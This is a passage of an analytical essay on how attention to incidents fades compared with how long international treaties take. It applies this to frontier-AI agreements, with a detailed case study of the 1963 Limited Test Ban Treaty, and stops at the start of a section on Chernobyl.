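# Sustaining political momentum for international frontier-AI agreements after an incident

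## How attention to an incident fades and how long treaties take

An international frontier-AI agreement is a commitment between governments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some would be legally binding treaties, while others are looser: a joint declaration, a shared testing programme, or an incident channel (an agreed line by which one government warns another of a dangerous AI event). In ordinary times governments hesitate to commit because the drawbacks, such as slower development, inspections, and perhaps a lost lead over a rival, come early and fall on identifiable firms and ministries, while the benefit is accidents that never happen.

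A frightening incident makes governments more willing to reach agreements for a time, as past nuclear agreements suggest. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. However, it usually takes years after an incident for a treaty to become binding, while public attention to most incidents peaks and collapses within two weeks. An agreement therefore needs something else to sustain it until it takes effect.

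The triggering event may be a salient incident, which makes a risk widely noticed whether or not it does great harm. It may also be a focusing event, political scientists' term for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the agenda. A near miss can be a salient incident without being a focusing event.

### Political momentum and its traces

Political momentum is governments' willingness to put in effort and make sacrifices to move an agreement to its next stage. Nobody can observe this willingness directly, but it shows in whether negotiators keep their deadlines, whether governments send ministers rather than deputies who must consult their capitals before agreeing to anything, and whether the obligations in the text grow stronger between drafts or weaken, as when "shall" becomes "should". Any one of these signs can mislead, since a head of government may attend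 a summit for publicity and a deadline is easy to keep if the text requires little. When all of them agree, they are fairly good evidence.

Public attention is one of the things that make governments willing to act, but it is distinct from political momentum. Researchers measure attention in page views, searches, mentions and news stories. People are tempted to treat it as momentum because it is much easier to count.

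Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, measured political attention by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and mid-1982 when a US federal organisation was founded, abolished or replaced. They preferred this measure to budgets because founding or abolishing an office takes an explicit decision, whereas spending can rise by itself as more people become entitled to a benefit. By the same reasoning, a parliamentary vote to ratify a treaty is a stronger sign of momentum than a paragraph of concern in a communiqué, because it requires a harder decision. Peters and Hogwood also conceded that their method has a weakness, since governments sometimes reorganise offices without changing the work they do.

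### What the theories predict about timing

The best-known account of fading interest is the economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Downs claimed that public perception of most domestic "crises" in America reflects a regular cycle of rising interest followed by boredom, more than any change in real conditions. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, few people besides experts and advocates know of the problem. In the second, a crisis brings it to public attention, in a mood Downs called alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, interest declines. The fifth is the post-problem stage, which Downs, as quoted by the policy scholar Matthew Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

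Downs predicted the order of the stages and the cause of the decline, but he gave no number of months and expected the stages to vary in length with the issue. He expected attention to fall because people learn what solving the problem would require and grow bored, even if the danger has not changed. The third stage, when people learn those requirements, looks the most dangerous for a treaty. Negotiators are then writing down who will pay, inspect and make concessions, so people learn from the negotiation the very things that, on Downs's account, reduce their support.

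The political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that run through government more or less independently: problems that officials recognise, proposals that specialists have been refining for years, and politics, meaning elections, public moods and majorities. A policy window is the short time in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Officials may notice a problem through a slow indicator, such as a rising count of deaths, or through a sudden event. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* points out that indicators often change without anybody acting on them, and that interest groups, agencies and policy entrepreneurs (people who invest their time in pushing a particular solution) use the numbers to advance ideas they already favour.

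This prediction about timing is more pessimistic than Downs's in that a window can close while the public is still alarmed, for instance when a government falls or when nobody has a workable text to offer. It is more optimistic in that windows also reopen, some of them on a known date, with a budget or a change of administration. Advocates can control whether the proposal exists before the window opens.

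Thomas Birkland, who has long studied disasters and policy, thought Kingdon's definition of a focusing event was too broad because it included powerful symbols and even policymakers' personal experiences. In a 2018 workshop paper, Birkland argued that researchers had in practice adopted only the part about sudden, unpredictable events, and he defended that narrower definition. It lets researchers collect many focusing events and compare their effects, as Birkland did in *After Disaster* for earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

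The results varied with the kind of event. Outrage over the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over legislation on oil-spill cleanups. Birkland found that the Three Mile Island reactor accident, whose effects were intangible and which came during an already polarised argument, had less concrete results. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field and can lead groups to mobilise. Some organised groups try to enlarge the issue after the event, while others try to contain it. How long the opening for policy change lasts therefore depends on who was organised beforehand and whether people can see the harm.

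Downs, Kingdon and Birkland all expect the best moment to come early, but they disagree about what ends it. For Downs, the public loses interest. For Kingdon, the streams separate. For Birkland, organised opponents contain the issue, or the event was never of a kind to sustain a campaign. If Downs is right, governments should sign before the costs are understood, or find a way to keep the public interested. If Kingdon is right, having a finished draft ready is more useful than another month of news coverage. Birkland's findings favour putting effort into the standing coalition. They also suggest that many AI incidents may not sustain a campaign, because they happen inside computer networks and leave nothing to photograph.

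A fourth theory, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory, starts from the observation that most policy does not change most of the time. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review of this literature, discusses it alongside Kingdon's framework, which it says has not explained the stability of agendas well. Baumgartner and Jones described "policy monopolies", in which a settled group controls both how people define an issue and which institutions may deal with it. Policy changes little until the monopoly breaks, then changes in a burst, after which a new arrangement can settle. On this reading, an incident matters chiefly if it shifts control of the issue to other people or institutions.

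Peters and Hogwood tested whether political activity in the United States dies away when public interest does. They noted that Downs had left unclear whether the public realises the costs before or after the government responds. The order matters a great deal, because if the government responds first, it has already created offices, staff and programmes, which do not automatically disappear when people lose interest. Their counts of organisational activity showed a cycle, with a clear peak decade in nearly every policy area, and the peaks fell during or immediately after the peak of public concern. But in five areas where they could compare the periods before and after (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport), activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. Much of the later activity consisted of replacing or merging bodies that the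 first wave had created.

The study measures change only by decade, relies on the researchers' own coding, and covers one national government, which can create an agency without asking other countries. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015), who reviewed the studies that test Downs's propositions, also describe his article as being about domestic policy, mainly on the American environment. International agreements have no central government to set up such an agency. Still, the finding is the most useful correction to Downs, because it shows that activity continues after attention fades if an institution was created at the peak.

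### How fast attention fades

Air crashes are convenient to study because they have an exact date, a known death toll and usually an encyclopaedia article within days. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, collected 1,496 aircraft accidents and incidents from English Wikipedia and 488 from the Spanish edition. For those recent enough to have usable traffic data (206 in English, 80 in Spanish), they followed daily page views for 50 days after the peak. They then fitted each series, on a logarithmic scale, with three straight segments joined at two break points estimated from the data. The first break, which marks the end of the steep initial fall, came between day 3 and day 10 in most cases.

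The number of deaths in a crash had no significant relation to how long intense attention lasted or how steeply it fell. Above roughly 40 deaths, the peak of attention did rise with the death toll. Among these deadlier crashes, a higher peak predicted more long-run interest, so a catastrophe leaves more lasting interest than a minor accident does. The peak also depended on the airline's home region, and with deaths held constant, the crash of a North American carrier drew about 50 times as many English-language views as that of an African one.

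A later study widened the range of events. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, took English Wikipedia views for earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people between mid-2015 and mid-2020, and followed each for 300 days. They stopped short of a year on purpose, since anniversaries bring readers back. They kept only events with a peak of at least 1,000 daily views that came within five days of the event, which left 34 earthquakes, 43 air accidents, 37 mass murders, 123 terrorist attacks and 8,684 deaths. Their formula is

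S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

where S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, as a share of the peak, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The first term stands for passing interest and shrinks by a constant proportion each day, at rate β. The second stands for readers with a lasting interest and shrinks ever more slowly, with α setting how slowly. C₁ and C₂ give the size of the two groups. Across the five kinds of event the median β lay between 0.39 and 0.45, which means that passing interest halves in less than two days. The median α lay between 0.22 and 0.48. The slow term overtook the fast one after 10 or 11 days in every category.

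That agreement between earthquakes and terrorist attacks is striking, and it is consistent with the air-crash study. However, a competing curve fit slightly better for deaths and mass murders. The typical fit explained between 73 and 85 per cent of the variation, so individual events differ a fair amount from the median.

The competing curve comes from *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021), which averaged the mentions of 2,362 public figures after they died and split the curve into a quickly fading part and a constant. The fading part fell below the constant after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter, and after about a month it made up only a quarter of the total. This time scale is much the same as the one for encyclopaedia traffic, which is reassuring because news coverage and tweets are closer to what politicians watch.

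Behind several of these models lies a distinction from the sociology of memory. Communicative memory lives in conversation and fades fast. Cultural memory lives in records, monuments and routines and fades slowly. Candia and colleagues turned the distinction into a formula in 2019, and Igarashi and colleagues credit them with showing that two exponential curves added together describe forgetting on a scale of years. In full it reads

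S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)]

Here S(t) is the attention a work receives at age t, in years, and N is the attention at the start, all of it in conversation. Conversation about the work fades at rate p, and some of it passes into records at rate r. The recorded memory fades at a slower rate, q. The curve drops steeply at first, while the first exponential dominates, and later only the second is left.

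In the formula, talk becomes record at a rate r, and a higher r leaves more behind, which is attractive to anyone who wants an agreement to last. But Candia and colleagues fitted the formula to citations of scientific papers and patents and to online interest in songs, films and athletes' biographies, rather than to incidents. The shift from talk to record took years in their data, compared with about ten days for disasters. The shape of the curve may therefore carry over to incidents, but the fitted numbers do not.

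*Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) found that public attention moves between topics faster than it used to. In a dataset of about 43 billion tweets, the average time a hashtag stayed among the 50 most used each hour fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 in 2016. Topics rose and fell more steeply, though their peaks were no higher. The same pattern appeared over longer periods in phrases in books, cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain it with a model from ecology, in which topics compete for a fixed supply of attention as species compete for food. In the model, a topic grows because people imitate one another, then exhausts its audience and is replaced by another. This cycle gets shorter when people produce and consume content faster.

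They found almost no acceleration in scientific citations or Wikipedia traffic. The decay rates above come from Wikipedia, so there is no strong reason to think they were out of date when Igarashi and colleagues measured them, though the data end in 2020. Attention probably fades faster for a politician who follows social media.

Attention to an old incident can also return when a new one occurs. *Memory Remains* (2016) gives the example of the Germanwings co-pilot who flew his aircraft into a mountain in March 2015. Views of the Wikipedia article on American Airlines Flight 587, an older crash, rose the same day and stayed up for several days, although no link joined the two articles. Scheduled events can also revive attention, and negotiators can arrange one, such as a conference. In the United States, interest in the Zika virus peaked in February 2016, with alerts from the World Health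 Organization and the US health authorities, and again in August, with the Olympic Games in Rio de Janeiro. *The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States* finds that Wikipedia views and coverage on television and the web moved closely together throughout.

Renewed attention is hard to rely on, because people can lose interest in a danger that persists and may react less to repeated shocks. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that Reddit comments and Wikipedia views in four countries fell sharply after their peak while case numbers and the volume of news stayed high, much as Downs would have expected. *Public Information Demand During the 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* compares Google searches for Ebola on a scale where the 2014 epidemic in West Africa scores 100. Searches peaked at only 5 during the 2018 to 2020 outbreak in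 the Democratic Republic of Congo, which killed 2,299 people, and at 6 during the 2026 outbreak of a less familiar species of the virus, so novelty seems to help a little. The outbreaks differed in size and place, and other news competed with each of them, so these figures cannot establish that fatigue caused the drop in searches.

### From mandate to implementation

A treaty begins with a mandate, in which a body with authority, such as a UN assembly or a summit of leaders, tells negotiators to start and roughly what to cover. Mandates are easy to grant in the weeks after an incident, but they stall over scope and choice of forum. States disagree about the forum because one that expects to lose the argument prefers a forum where it holds a veto.

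Negotiators turn the mandate into a treaty text. At this stage the burdens on each country become specific, and in forums that work by consensus, one determined government can hold up all the others. Delegations can finish sooner by leaving out the hard parts. A framework convention sets general duties and creates a forum, but openly leaves the concrete limits to later protocols, each of which must also go through national parliaments. Some treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, reduce this later delay by allowing adjustments, which are changes to the treaty's limits that bind the parties without new ratification.

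Signature comes next. It shows what leaders intend, but in most cases it does not yet bind the state to the treaty's obligations. The state must first consent to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after a vote at home. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) describes how this can go wrong. The formal requirements may be hard to meet. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 but could not get the 67 Senate votes he needed, and Belgium's procedure for an investment treaty with Colombia involved two federal chambers and three regional governments. The obstacle may also have nothing to do with the treaty. According to Haftel and Thompson, Senate Republicans held up the New START arms treaty with Russia as part of a wider strategy against President Obama. Every ratification takes political capital that a leader could use for something else, and a year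 after an incident, other priorities will be competing for it.

Governments often foresee these difficulties and decline to sign treaties they cannot ratify. Haftel and Thompson's interviews suggest that negotiators are usually surprised when a partner fails to ratify. Consistent with this, their statistics show that ratification is faster where political systems are open and predictable, so that each side can judge in advance whether the other's parliament will approve the treaty. Higher legal hurdles slow ratification, and so do broader political constraints on the executive, though only under some conditions.

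A treaty enters into force on the date it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves the conditions to the negotiators, who usually require a certain number of ratifications and sometimes require ratification by particular states. Diallo (2014), in *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, a student paper that coded 74 treaties, argues that negotiators name particular states because they fear free riders. Where a country's restraint achieves nothing or puts it at a disadvantage unless its rivals show the same restraint, each country wants to see the others bound first. Only one of 21 human-rights treaties had such a requirement, since a state that respects its own citizens' rights loses nothing if its neighbour does not. The requirement also lets each named state block the whole agreement, and that is why the Comprehensive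 Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which Clinton signed, has never entered into force. An agreement to slow or limit frontier AI would have a severe free-rider problem, so its negotiators would probably face pressure to include such a requirement.

The last stage, implementation, means passing national laws, hiring inspectors, paying contributions and filing reports. It can fail without attracting attention, as budgets shrink and reports arrive late. Without verification (the means of checking that parties keep an agreement), nobody can be sure who has stopped complying. Peters and Hogwood's point about organisations applies fully by this stage, because an office with a budget and staff has its own reasons to keep going.

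### How long the stages last

Researchers began collecting systematic data on the length of multilateral negotiations only fairly recently. In *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) assembled a dataset of 170 agreements in several fields and recorded how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. They describe such negotiations as often long and laborious. Like most work on the subject, their dataset includes only talks that ended in an agreement, since failed talks leave no treaty to record. Averages based only on successful talks make treaty-making look quicker and more certain than it is.

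The data are firmer for the time between agreement on a treaty's text and its entry into force. A table by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns on intellectual property and access to medicines, lists both dates for 50 treaties, along with the number of ratifications each required. The median wait was 3.56 years for the 29 treaties on intellectual property and 1.86 years for the other 21, even though the intellectual-property treaties typically required only five ratifications and the others 20. So the number of ratifications required explains little on its own. The 1992 climate framework convention needed 50 and had them in under two years, and the Outer Space Treaty took about ten months to enter into force, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties needed 35 and waited more than ten years.

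The medians are safer to use than the means. KEI's table gives 2009 instead of 1999 as the year the Mine Ban Treaty entered into force. Correcting the date lowers the second group's mean from 3.4 years to about 2.9 but hardly changes the median. KEI also chose its treaties for an argument about intellectual property rather than at random, and the calculation excludes treaties that had not entered into force because they have no duration. Waiting times are also biased because a treaty that needs 20 ratifications can enter into force once the twentieth state ratifies, while the governments whose participation matters most may ratify much later. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, concluded in 1997, did not enter into force until 2005.

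Haftel and Thompson's dataset is far larger. It covers the time from signature to entry into force for more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Both sides ratified about half of the treaties within two years, but a quarter, more than 600, were still not in force at the end of 2005. Completion varied widely by country. Japan had completed all 15 of its treaties and Hungary 56 of 58, while Brazil had signed 14 in the 1990s and ratified none. The study used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that something happens in a given period if it has not happened yet. This method keeps unfinished treaties in the sample, so the results do not suffer from the bias toward success. However, these are low-profile treaties between two parties that both expect to gain money, so one would expect arms control to be harder.

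*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) covers the ratification of disarmament treaties from 1976 to 2020. Of these collections of treaties, this one is the closest to an agreement on a dangerous technology. States were slower to join treaties with strong obligations, and slower when they had a rivalry with another state. They joined faster when a treaty was precisely worded or gave tasks such as interpretation or monitoring to a third party. Evidence that alliances speed up ratification was weak.

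Onderco and Vignoli's findings suggest that strong obligations delay ratification and that vague wording, which negotiators in a hurry tend to use, does not prevent the delay. The findings should be read with some caution, because governments that already agree with each other may write more precise treaties and would have ratified quickly anyway.

### The two clocks compared

If attention to an incident halved every 30 days, a rate chosen purely for illustration, it would halve five times in five months, leaving 1/32, or about 3 per cent, of the original.

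A less arbitrary version can use the measured rates. For air accidents, Igarashi and colleagues' median values are 0.45 for β, 0.31 for α, and 10 days for the switch between the two terms. Setting the first term to the full peak on day 0 and making the two terms equal on day 10 then determines the remaining values.

| Days after the peak | Halving every 30 days (illustration) | Curve from the median values for air accidents |
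|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 12% |
| 10 | 79% | 2.2% |
| 30 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 60 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 150 | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The other four kinds of event give between 0.4 and 0.6 per cent on day 150. These figures are rough because they combine separate medians and so describe no actual event, the constants rest on an assumption about the peak, and follow-up news (an inquiry, a trial, the recovery of a flight recorder) would raise the curve. García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that such secondary shocks were the main reason their model sometimes fitted badly. Page views are also only a proxy for the attention of voters and ministers. An incident that seemed to threaten everyone might hold attention longer than a plane crash, and none of the samples includes an incident caused by AI.

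Even so, the illustration shows interest falling far too slowly at first. It takes five months to reach a level that measured interest reaches in about nine days. Later, it shows interest falling too far, because real interest stops halving and settles at a low level that has hardly changed by the tenth month.

Chernobyl's conventions took five months to adopt, which is very fast, but intense attention of the kind measured above would have ended more than four months earlier. If an agreement took a year to negotiate and then KEI's median of 1.86 years to enter into force, it would begin to bind nearly three years after the incident. Attention rarely lasts until a treaty is signed, let alone until it enters into force. It can last long enough for governments to agree on a mandate, set a date for the first session and name a negotiator with some authority, all of which they can do in days if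 somebody has the papers ready. After that, the agreement depends on the officials, specialists, companies and campaigners who are still following the matter on day 150, including some who would like it to fail.

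## The Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect 347 days after the Cuban missile crisis ended, about a third of the nearly three years that a more typical treaty might need. Two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated it with Britain, an American ally that had its own nuclear weapons. Only those three had to ratify it, and they had been discussing a ban since the mid-1950s. They had aimed to end all nuclear tests but settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

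### The talks before October 1962

In 1954 the American nuclear test Bravo showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout and contributed to the death of one of the crew. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified US documents with a narrative, describes how fear of fallout then fed a worldwide campaign against testing. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing.

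By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on a ban that exempted only small underground tests, which a temporary moratorium would cover. The leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, possibly at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of a deal at the summit. Soviet testing resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and American testing followed within weeks. A salient incident can therefore wreck an agreement as well as help one, and the U-2 incident set back the test ban before the Cuban missile crisis helped it.

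The talks were nevertheless active again before the missile crisis. The United States and Britain proposed a full draft treaty on 27 August 1962. On 28 September, in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the Soviet leader discussed an American suggestion that they reach an agreement by 1 January 1963.

### From the crisis to entry into force

The confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba ended on 28 October 1962. In his message to Khrushchev that day, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *239. Editorial Note*, Kennedy included the test ban among the matters to take up "as we step back from danger". Khrushchev wrote on 19 December that with the crisis over, the two leaders could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. The January deadline passed without agreement, and the two governments argued about inspections for months.

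The first agreement to come out of the crisis was the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (Federation of American Scientists, 1963) in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it took effect that day. Each government agreed to keep its end of the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* quotes the American view that the link should generally be for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. The agreement limited no weapons and needed no inspectors, which helps explain why it was the easiest step to agree on. The US-China incident channel of September 2026 is similar. The White House, in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963), called the hotline agreement a "limited but practical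 step" and hoped that wider measures would follow.

Secret messages between the leaders and Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June had meanwhile improved relations. Kennedy sent the veteran diplomat W. Averell Harriman to Moscow, and Britain sent Lord Hailsham, a government minister. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, an account of the negotiations, the negotiators finished the text in ten days.

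| Date | Step | Days after the crisis ended |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 1962 | Kennedy and Khrushchev end the crisis | 0 |
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline memorandum signed and in force | 235 |
| 15 July 1963 | Three-power talks open in Moscow | 260 |
| 25 July 1963 | Negotiators initial the treaty | 270 |
| 5 August 1963 | Foreign ministers sign it | 281 |
| 24 September 1963 | US Senate consents, 80 to 19 | 331 |
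| 10 October 1963 | Treaty enters into force | 347 |

The dates for the treaty's signature, Senate vote and entry into force come from the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, which also reprints the treaty. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the Senate vote a day earlier. That source and *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* date Kennedy's ratification to 7 October, while Burr and Montford date it to 5 October.

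Signs of political momentum were mixed that year. The leaders wrote to each other personally and sent senior envoys, but they missed their deadline, and the central obligation narrowed from a ban on all tests to a ban on some.

### Why the comprehensive ban failed

The LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a history by the US arms control agency, attributes the failure to agree on a comprehensive ban to a dispute over how to verify a ban on underground tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. American officials believed that instruments could not tell many of these events apart, and that inspectors therefore needed to be able to visit some of the sites. Soviet officials said each country's own instruments were enough.

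Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, explained in *171. Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that the United States had asked for one inspection for every five unidentified seismic events. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year on their territory, which gave 12 inspections, while higher American estimates gave a maximum of 20. By late 1962 better instruments had allowed Dean to lower the request to between eight and ten. The Soviet Union offered two or three.

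A simple calculation shows what was at stake in these numbers. Suppose there are 60 unidentified events in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose n sites at random. The probability that they visit at least one test site is

P = 1 − C(55, n) / C(60, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With three inspections the probability is 23 per cent, with six it is 42 per cent, and with ten it is 61 per cent. If there is only one secret test, the probability is 5 per cent with three inspections and 17 per cent with ten. Real inspectors would do better than chance because intelligence would guide them, and the figures assume that they recognise a test site when they see one. The gap between the two sides was therefore a real difference in deterrence, though even the low Soviet figure would have made a series of secret tests risky.

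A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. Khrushchev believed that Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States might accept two to four inspections, so he thought his December offer of two or three met the American figure. Kennedy replied on 28 December that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). Dean insisted on the same point in his own letter, but he wrote it to defend himself, and there is no Soviet record to check it against.

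Neither side treated the number as a purely scientific matter. Burr and Montford show that Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed society, so Soviet fears of espionage had some basis. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The US Air Force had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, which strengthened the American case for more inspections. The work was so secret that the error took several years to discover.

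Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, but he also needed the Senate's consent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to continue testing, and their open opposition would have doomed a treaty. The Senate might have rejected a comprehensive ban even if Khrushchev had agreed to six inspections.

A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water avoided the argument over inspections. Other countries can detect such explosions from outside the testing state's territory by the signals they give off and, for atmospheric tests, by radioactive debris. None of the treaty's five articles provides for inspections. Underground explosions remained legal unless they spread debris beyond the country's borders. This solution depended on the physics of explosions and may have no counterpart for AI models.

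### How much the crisis contributed

The case that the crisis led to an agreement is strongest for the hotline. PNND, a network of parliamentarians that campaigns for nuclear disarmament, notes that the idea and drafts of such a link dated from 1954 and that the crisis gave the final push. The crisis explains better than anything else in the period why two governments suddenly wanted a link they had managed without for nine years.

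The evidence is weaker for the treaty. Both leaders connected the test ban with the crisis in their letters, and Burr and Montford accept that the danger increased interest on both sides. But the talks were under way before the crisis, and Khrushchev refused a limited ban until the late spring of 1963, at least half a year after the crisis ended. If fear alone had produced the treaty, the main concession would probably have come sooner.

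Public alarm over fallout explains the treaty's scope better than its timing. The alarm was already nine years old by 1963. It had grown in 1959, when radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *August 5, 1963-President Kennedy's Nuclear Test Ban Treaty signed in Moscow, Russia* recounts. It gave governments a reason to stop atmospheric tests in particular, and years of campaigning had prepared the public to support ratification. The Moscow negotiations could finish in ten days because drafts already existed. The United States had proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, which fits Kingdon's view that a proposal must be ready before a policy window opens.

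The two leaders also wanted a test ban for reasons that had little to do with Cuba. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he worried most about China. Soviet officials worried about West Germany and about an American plan for a shared European nuclear force at sea. Of the explanations other than the missile crisis, the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing best fits the treaty's timing. It worsened during the July talks, and Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate. But that is an American reading of Soviet motives, and most of the documents Burr and Montford published also come from the US side.

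The crisis probably brought the treaty forward by making both leaders want a visible success and getting them into the habit of writing to each other. The crisis probably would not have been enough without the drafts and the dispute with China. The near-agreement of 1960 suggests that the powers could have reached some kind of test ban without a nuclear confrontation.

### What followed the partial ban

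The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original parties, and 108 countries eventually signed. The health benefit was large. A 2001 American government study cited by Burr and Montford tentatively concluded that earlier fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. China and France did not join. The treaty failed to stop China, the country that had worried Kennedy most, which exploded its first device in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive.

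Underground testing became routine. Some explosions vented radioactive gas and particles across borders, possibly in breach of the treaty, but the National Security Archive (2013) found that both superpowers avoided criticising each other in public over this. The hotline fared better, and the two governments improved it in 1971 and 1984.

The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared past "warning shots" with possible AI incidents, argues that the hotline and the test ban provided a foundation for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and for the 1972 arms limitation agreement, SALT I. The order of events is consistent with this, and reaching one agreement may well have made the next less daunting. But even before October 1962, Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. That shared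 interest could have produced both the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if the first did not lead to the second.

The comprehensive test ban was not adopted until 1996. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) reports that negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, ended that August without agreement. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September. The treaty still cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), it had 179 parties at the end of August 2026 but lacked nine of the 44. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023. In late 2025,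 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

Even so, the world has seen fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, lists 293 of a planned 321 monitoring stations as certified. The body's secretariat has operated since 1997, which shows that an office can outlast the enthusiasm that created it. It cannot replace the missing ratifications, though. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in September 2026 that the treaty's on-site inspections, which negotiators could not agree on in 1963, remain unavailable until the treaty enters into force.

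### Whether the partial treaty used up momentum

A partial agreement can use up political momentum by solving only the part of a problem that people notice. The 1963 treaty dealt with fallout, which had reached people's food, and so removed the campaign's most persuasive grievance. Underground tests in Nevada or Kazakhstan usually affected nobody outside the area. Burr and Montford call the treaty a sign of a "deeper failure", and they date the revival of the test-ban movement to the end of the Cold War. The Joint Chiefs, the strongest opponents of a wider ban, approved the treaty only on conditions that covered future nuclear testing, so the administration gave them assurances about testing to get the treaty through the Senate.

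This argument has two weaknesses. Documents from the National Security Archive show that in July 1978 President Carter's secretary of state and his arms control director were still urging him to pursue a comprehensive ban as central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, so officials had not simply lost interest. The argument also assumes that continued fallout would eventually have forced a compromise on inspections, but nine years of fallout had failed to do so by 1963. Holding out for a comprehensive ban would have meant more atmospheric tests in the meantime, and more deaths.

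The partial treaty probably reduced public pressure for a comprehensive ban, but it is doubtful that this pressure would have produced one in the 1960s. Accepting the narrow treaty therefore looks like the right decision. However, its provisions for further steps were weaker than they needed to be. In the preamble, the parties declare themselves determined to continue negotiations towards ending all tests, but the treaty sets no date for the next round, and any amendment needs the approval of all three original parties.

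## Chernobyl and the nuclear safety conventions

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Governments adopted two treaties in response within five months. The Early Notification Convention requires a country to warn others when radioactive material from an accident may cross its borders, and the Assistance Convention sets out how a country can ask for help and how others should answer. Governments took eight years to agree on a third treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which concerns how safely countries run their reactors before anything goes wrong. They negotiated all three at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna organisation linked to the United Nations that promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons.

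### From the explosion to binding safety rules

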